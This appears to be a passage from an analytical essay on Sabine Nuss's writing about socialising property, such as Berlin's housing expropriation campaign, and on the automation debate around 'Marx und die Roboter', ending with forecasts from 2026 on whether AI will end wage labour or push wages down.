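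Article 15 goes further by allowing parliament to pass a law that transfers land, natural resources and means of production into common ownership or another form of economy run for the common benefit, again with compensation. Expropriation under Article 14 makes room for a road or a coal mine, while Article 15, which no one had used by 2022, could change the purpose of a whole industry.

The campaign Deutsche Wohnen & Co. enteignen ("Expropriate Deutsche Wohnen and Co.") wants to use it against Berlin's large property companies. Almost 85 per cent of Berliners rent their homes. In a referendum on 26 September 2021, more than a million people, nearly 60 per cent of those voting, supported the proposal. The vote did not itself transfer any flats, but the Senate, Berlin's government, appointed a commission of experts. The campaigner Nina Scholz told LuXemburg that they had kept the word "expropriation"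 because nobody understood "socialisation".

Nuss had backed the idea two years earlier. She pointed out that federal, state and local governments had sold more than two million flats since the 1990s, and that the number of social housing units with controlled rents had fallen from 3.6 million in 1992 to under 1.5 million in 2012. She also cited a recent Federal Constitutional Court ruling that the guarantee of property does not protect a landlord's hope of getting the highest possible rent. She considered rent caps a good first step, but thought they only limit the damage afterwards.

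A pamphlet by the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung lists the usual objections to the Berlin plan, beginning with the objection that it creates no new housing. Nuss replies that private builders do not supply the missing flats either. In 2015 fewer than 50,000 of the 217,000 homes completed in Germany were for rent, and new flats are the most expensive. This answers people who would leave everything to the market, but by her own figures Berlin lacked about 120,000 flats for its poorer households, and changing the ownership of existing flats would not add any. The change could keep rents down, unless the compensation is so high that tenants end up paying it off. Nuss does not estimate how much the compensation would be.

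### A house run by its residents

Nuss compares homes rented from a company with a house that its residents lease and run themselves. She gives no figures, but if upkeep, repairs and reserves cost 600 euros a month for each flat and a company charges 800, the extra 200 is its return. Residents who run the house can choose not to charge this, and they decide together what to repair and how much to save. They could also charge a neighbour who has lost a job 400 euros and cover the other 200 between them.

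Several other cases fall between these two. Owner-occupiers have no power over anyone. Someone who lets a single flat to provide for old age is often a wage earner living off another wage earner's pay. A tenant may pay into a pension fund that invests in her own landlord, and the landlord may then raise her rent to improve the fund's return.

Private and common ownership also depend on each other. In a block where each flat has a different owner, the staircase has to belong to all of them, because a sole owner could close it and make the other flats useless. Nuss argues that private firms similarly need roads, water and basic research that would not be profitable for them to provide.

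Nuss acknowledges the limits of self-managed housing. Residents have to find time after work, build up reserves from limited wages, and borrow money that they can repay only while they keep their jobs. In the example, part of the 200 euros they save might go to a bank as interest. Such houses also often take in people who have failed in the labour market, which strains a group that already has little money. She therefore calls the houses places of learning that are always precarious.

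### Incentives, planning and state power

Göbel argues that people invest more in their education, work and ideas if they can be sure of keeping the returns. Nuss repeats her point that wage earners work under compulsion, and adds that firms innovate because their competitors would otherwise ruin them. She also argues that this pressure leads them to develop the wrong products, since the market offers many anti-wrinkle creams while important medicines are missing because too few paying customers need them.

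This is a good account of why people work now. But Nuss wants to free them from both kinds of pressure, and she does not explain who would then do the unpleasant jobs or what would push a self-managed firm to improve. She could keep differences in pay, since she does not object to personal property. Göbel's point about liability is harder to answer. Owners who stand to lose their own money have a reason to weigh risks carefully, and Nuss does not say in any of these essays who would bear the loss if a jointly run firm failed.

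She has even less of an answer on coordination. Göbel cites two economists from the employer-funded German Economic Institute, Michael Hüther and Hubertus Bardt, who say that nobody can plan centrally how markets and supply chains will develop. Prices do some of the coordinating. In emissions trading, for example, the state limits total emissions and firms buy and sell permits, so the cuts happen where they cost least. Nuss objects that competing firms produce in secret without knowing whether they will sell anything, and that workers lose their jobs when firms get it wrong. She also says that markets respond only to needs backed by money. Both criticisms are fair, but they do not explain how thousands of self-managed firms would divide up materials such as steel.

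Nuss admitted in 2021 that it is "anything but clear" how a society would reorganise an economy that now runs through an anonymous market. The LuXemburg editors propose planning from below through councils, but they do not work out the details either. This gap matters because economic planning was a central aim of earlier socialisation movements, as Berfelde and Blumenfeld found in *Von der Vergesellschaftung zur Planung und wieder zurück* (2024).

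Nuss and Göbel partly agree on state power. Göbel warns that a state which owns firms also writes the rules for their competitors, and he says that cliques, not the people, ran East Germany's "people's own" enterprises. Nuss also rejects nationalisation, though mainly because the state depends on growth. Yet only a legislature can use Article 15, and in her housing essay the city would take control of the flats. She says democratic control would have to ensure that the flats serve only as homes. She also mentions the danger that a later government could sell them again, but doesn't say how democratic control could prevent it.

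A majority could also turn this power against people it dislikes. Pfaff warns of this in the collection for which Nuss wrote the foreword. One of his contributors, Tatjana Söding, points out that the Nazis suspended the constitutional guarantee of property in February 1933 and used expropriation as a means of extermination, while much of the capitalist class profited from their economic policy. Nuss would hardly call that democratic control, but in her essays she leaves open which rights a minority would keep against a majority that also ran the economy.

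## Automation, AI and human labour

In her essays on ownership, Nuss says little about what happens to workers when the owner buys a machine that can do their jobs. She took up this question as co-editor of *Marx und die Roboter* (2019), a collection of 17 chapters on robots, AI and digital platforms. Her co-editor was Florian Butollo, who researches work and globalisation at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Pluto Press published an English translation, *Marx and the Robots*, in February 2022. Nuss and Butollo wrote the introduction, but she has no chapter of her own. Some of the contributors contradict each other, so their claims cannot simply be attributed to her.

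### Fears and hopes about technology

In its description of the book, Karl Dietz Verlag contrasts people who warn that living labour is about to disappear with people who see new chances for growth, or even for overcoming capitalism. The British journalist Paul Mason had made the best-known case for the hope of overcoming capitalism in *PostCapitalism* (2015). He argued that information is hard to charge for because copying it costs almost nothing, and that machines reduce the work people need to do. He saw volunteer projects outside the market, such as Wikipedia, as the start of a new economy inside the old one. Oekonux had said much the same about free software.

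Butollo and Kalff (2017) criticised Mason in *Entsteht der Postkapitalismus im Kapitalismus*, two years before the collection appeared. They found it astonishing that the left, after years of complaining that commodities were spreading into more and more areas of life, now talked about projects leading out of capitalism. Their article appeared in PROKLA, the journal Nuss had helped to edit, so the collection may have grown partly out of this dispute.

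In *Karl Marx und die Roboter*, a review for Jungle World, Wimmer (2019) reports that the contributors accuse both sides of fetishising technology, meaning that they credit machines with effects that depend on who uses them and for what purpose. On this view, no app or platform can abolish private property, markets or capital by itself. Nuss had argued the same about free software. The charge is a little unfair to Mason. Butollo and Kalff themselves describe his book as a comprehensive strategic plan, and he would hardly need a plan if he expected technology to end capitalism unaided.

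### An old prediction

The sociologist Judy Wajcman opens the collection by reviewing several books that predict mass unemployment. Graham-Leigh, who reviewed the English edition for the socialist website Counterfire, quotes Wajcman's summary that they all insist "this time it is different". The books accept that displaced farm workers found jobs in factories and that the service sector grew later, but they don't treat this history as a guide to the future. Wajcman is sceptical, and asks why people talk about AI so breathlessly. Part of her answer comes from the sociologist John Urry, who noticed a turn towards catastrophe in social thought from about 2003.

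Karsten Uhl's chapter traces the idea of a factory without people, which is about two hundred years old. During the twentieth century, the idea alternately raised hopes of escaping monotonous work and fears of being replaced. Wimmer adds that Andrew Ure, a British champion of the factory system, expected as early as 1835 that automatic machinery would gradually make skilled workers unnecessary. In the 1980s, Germans debated the idea of an office without people.

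This history is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it cannot show that the prediction will always fail. Displaced workers found new jobs because machines still could not do many tasks. Whether that happens again depends on which tasks remain, which is hard to infer from the history of looms and assembly lines.

### When a firm buys a machine

Firms judge a machine by whether it costs less than the wages it replaces, rather than by whether it saves work. Nuss and her co-authors include this rule in their *Capital* workbook, and it underlies much of the collection.

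Suppose a machine costs 100,000 euros a year and does the work of three people. If they earn 30,000 euros each, they cost the firm 90,000, which is less than the machine, so the firm keeps them even though the machine could spare them the work. If they earn 40,000 each, they cost 120,000, and the firm saves 20,000 a year by replacing them with the same machine.

Marx's theory of surplus value makes the difference larger. At the rate of surplus value in the workbook example, 60 per cent, three workers on 30,000 euros add value worth 144,000 in a year:

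90,000 in wages + 54,000 in surplus value = 144,000

Providing the machine takes labour worth 100,000, so society would save labour by using it. But the firm pays for only part of its workers' labour, so it has no reason to buy it. A society that chose machines to save work would use more of them than firms do. Marx mentions in *Capital* that women in England still sometimes hauled canal boats instead of horses because their labour was so cheap.

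Kim Moody, an American writer and trade unionist, applies the same reasoning to robots. He writes that technology "does not introduce itself to the factory or warehouse". Managers install it after raising the money on the promise of higher profits. Moody finds that robots contributed to the loss of manufacturing jobs but were not the main cause. Firms raised productivity more through lean production, which gets more work out of fewer people. In the example, if managers can make two people on 40,000 euros each do the work of three, the firm pays them 80,000 euros and the machine is too expensive again.

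Moody thought automation would spread much faster only after a long period of stable growth and rising profit rates. He wrote this in 2017 and 2018, when such a period looked unlikely. Graham-Leigh raises the objection that his argument concerns expensive equipment and that lightweight robots might be different. Sabine Pfeiffer's chapter suggests they were not. The head of development at one manufacturer told his team that they had put millions into a robot nobody needed.

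Pfeiffer also found buyers who did not follow the cost rule. Another manufacturer admitted that managing directors often bought its robot because they had seen one at a trade fair and a golfing friend already owned one. Firms that buy this way may eventually lose out to competitors, but the rule does not predict every decision.

### Robots, users and profit

Elena Louisa Lange's chapter implies that a fully automated economy, the subject of a question in the *Capital* courses, would produce no value. A robot earns no wage and has no family to raise, so an employer cannot keep an unpaid part of its working day.

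On this theory, automation tends to lower the average rate of profit, which is the surplus divided by everything employers have spent. Imagine that all employers together spend 100 on machines and materials and 100 on wages, and that their workers add 160. The surplus is 60:

60 ÷ (100 + 100) = 30 per cent

Now they replace half the workers and spend 150 on machines and materials and 50 on wages. The remaining workers add only 80, which leaves a surplus of 30:

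30 ÷ (150 + 50) = 15 per cent

Graham-Leigh explains that a single firm still has a reason to automate because it can take a larger share of the total surplus from competitors that use more labour.

But machines also make goods cheaper. If workers can buy the same food and clothes for 20 instead of 50, the surplus rises to 60 again, and the rate of profit is 60 ÷ 170, or about 35 per cent. Michael Heinrich, who wrote the 2001 paper on free software with Nuss, rejects Marx's law of falling profits for roughly this reason. The surplus would have to disappear regardless of wages only if no workers were left.

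Timo Daum's chapter presents AI as, "for now", the latest machine of digital capitalism. Graham-Leigh reads Daum and Sebastian Sevignani as saying that platforms exploit their users' labour, for example when people train an algorithm by using it. She disagrees, arguing that Facebook sells advertisers its knowledge of users, who are no more at work than someone answering a market researcher's questions on the telephone.

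Her comparison is convincing for Facebook. It fits less well when companies train AI on people's writing, because the writing is used to make the product. Even then, the writers have not sold their labour-power to the company. In Marx's terms, the company has obtained a raw material for free, which may be unfair but is not exploitation as he defined it.

### Worse jobs and the question of resistance

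Wimmer sums up the collection's forecast as worse jobs rather than less work. Felix Gnisa describes how Uber's platform lets the company monitor and rate its drivers in detail. Phoebe Moore connects tracking devices at work with anxiety, burnout and overwork. Graham-Leigh adds that people who expect robots to replace them soon are less likely to refuse a manager's request to wear a fitness tracker.

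Wimmer mainly objects that readers learn nothing about how workers could fight back today or which kinds of organisation would help them. He goes slightly too far, because the collection does discuss alternatives. Nadine Müller's chapter deals with the democratisation of work, which she treats as a productive force in its own right. In *Die Steuerungswende*, Jochum and Schaupp (2019) examine whether sustainable and democratic economic planning is possible in the digital age. But Uber's drivers cannot learn how to win a dispute with the company from a plan for running an economy, so Wimmer is probably right on that point. Graham-Leigh also finds the book weakest on workplace struggle. She attributes this to its age, since it predates the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021, which showed how much everyone depends on nurses, carers and delivery drivers.

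Nuss continued to work on planning in 2021, when she and Daum edited *Die unsichtbare Hand des Plans* ("The invisible hand of the plan"), on coordination and calculation in digital capitalism. The journal Soziopolis reviewed the book under the title *Planwirtschaft 2.0* (2021) ("Planned economy 2.0"). Coordination is the least developed part of Nuss's own essays about socialisation. In *Democratising the forces of re/production*, Schaupp (2023) presents AI planning as a "sensing apparatus" for a degrowth economy, one that deliberately produces and consumes less.

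### PROKLA on AI in 2024

Nuss has apparently not commented publicly on generative AI, AI risk or AI regulation since 2022, when ChatGPT came out. PROKLA devoted its December 2024 issue to AI, but four other people wrote the opening essay. Butollo contributed to an article on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and monitor staff.

The opening essay in *Mythos der Maschine*, by Heiland, Schütt and colleagues (2024), stayed close to the sceptical line of the 2019 collection. They wrote that AI had rarely been revolutionary at work and had mostly replaced or supplemented fairly trivial tasks. They accepted that it could transform whole occupations, but expected this to happen in small steps, over which employers and staff would bargain. They also cited the economic historian Aaron Benanav, who blamed the trouble in labour markets on industrial overcapacity and low investment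 rather than technology. Benanav expected language models to affect programming, technical writing and legal writing most. He said nobody knew whether coding assistants would raise or lower demand for programmers, since lower costs might lead customers to order software they had previously gone without.

Heiland and colleagues' analysis is strongest on the work behind AI. Workers on online platforms, many of them in poorer countries, label training data, correct the software while it runs and check its results. They do this for low pay and under constant pressure, and unlike Facebook users, they are clearly working for someone else's profit.

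The essay is also relevant to Nuss's 2012 claim that computers had given countless people means of production. Although a musician can own a laptop, hardly anyone can own the data centres that large AI models need. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 65 per cent of the cloud computing market, and most developers of large models have to rent computing capacity or work with a big technology company. Heiland and colleagues expect AI to strengthen these companies further.

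They also report that only 15 per cent of the important publications in machine learning dealt with general social needs, and 1 per cent with possible harms. The cost rule cannot explain these priorities, because it only covers the decision to buy a machine that already exists. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli 2026) similarly criticises value theories in general, which explain the economics of automation but usually leave out how people design the machines.

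Heiland and colleagues are less convincing on the dangers of AI. They treat talk of an AI apocalypse as a new kind of sales pitch that attracts capital and distracts from present harms. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Such talk may well help to sell AI, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true, so its motive is not evidence of how large the danger is.

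### Programmers in 2026

Wimmer quotes the collection's general view that digitalisation is "ein zaghafter Suchprozess" (a tentative search), not an upheaval. He does not name the author of the phrase, so it is unclear whether Nuss wrote it. The phrase no longer describes programming, where AI agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, much more than the trivial work Heiland and colleagues described two years ago.

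The collection's evidence from factories was a poor guide to this case. Liu (2025) points out in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era* that older automation replaced mechanical tasks in factories and fields, while professionals were safe because machines could not do their thinking. The costs also differ, since a factory has to invest heavily in robots before it saves any wages, whereas a software firm can rent a model and stop paying if it proves useless. The cost rule still applies, but Moody's reason for expecting slow progress mostly does not, because data centre owners now make the heavy investment.

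The sceptics of 2019 thus underestimated how quickly machines would take over skilled work such as programming, but Benanav's question about the demand for programmers remains open. Suppose AI halves the time it takes to write a program. Programmers will have as much work as before if customers order twice as many programs, but a quarter less if orders rise by only half.

### The end of wages or lower wages

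In September 2026 two German magazines published very different forecasts. In *KI als das Ende der Lohnarbeit* (2026), published in Blätter, Philipp Humm argues that AI has realised what Marx called the general intellect, a society's shared knowledge built into its machines. In his view, output could then grow without human labour, and paid work can no longer give people a place in society. He warns that civilisation will decay unless a radical democratic reform succeeds.

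In *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne*, published by Jacobin, Teles (2026) expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys in the short run. Teles argues that employers will use it to devalue labour and push wages down unless workers treat its introduction as a class struggle and fight for public control. Teles also recalls earlier warnings, including a 2013 Oxford study which estimated that computers threatened 47 per cent of American jobs.

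Under the cost rule, either forecast could come true. If the machine costs 100,000 euros a year, three workers on 40,000 each can keep their jobs by accepting about 33,000. The employer can get this pay cut without buying the machine, as long as the threat is believable. Graham-Leigh suspects that the prospect of robots could therefore raise profits more than real robots would.

If the machine's price drops to 45,000 euros, the three would have to work for less than 15,000 each. Hardly anyone in Germany could live on that, so they lose their jobs. Teles's forecast fits the higher price and Humm's the lower one. But Humm also has to assume that AI becomes this cheap for nearly every kind of work, including any new jobs the displaced workers might otherwise find.
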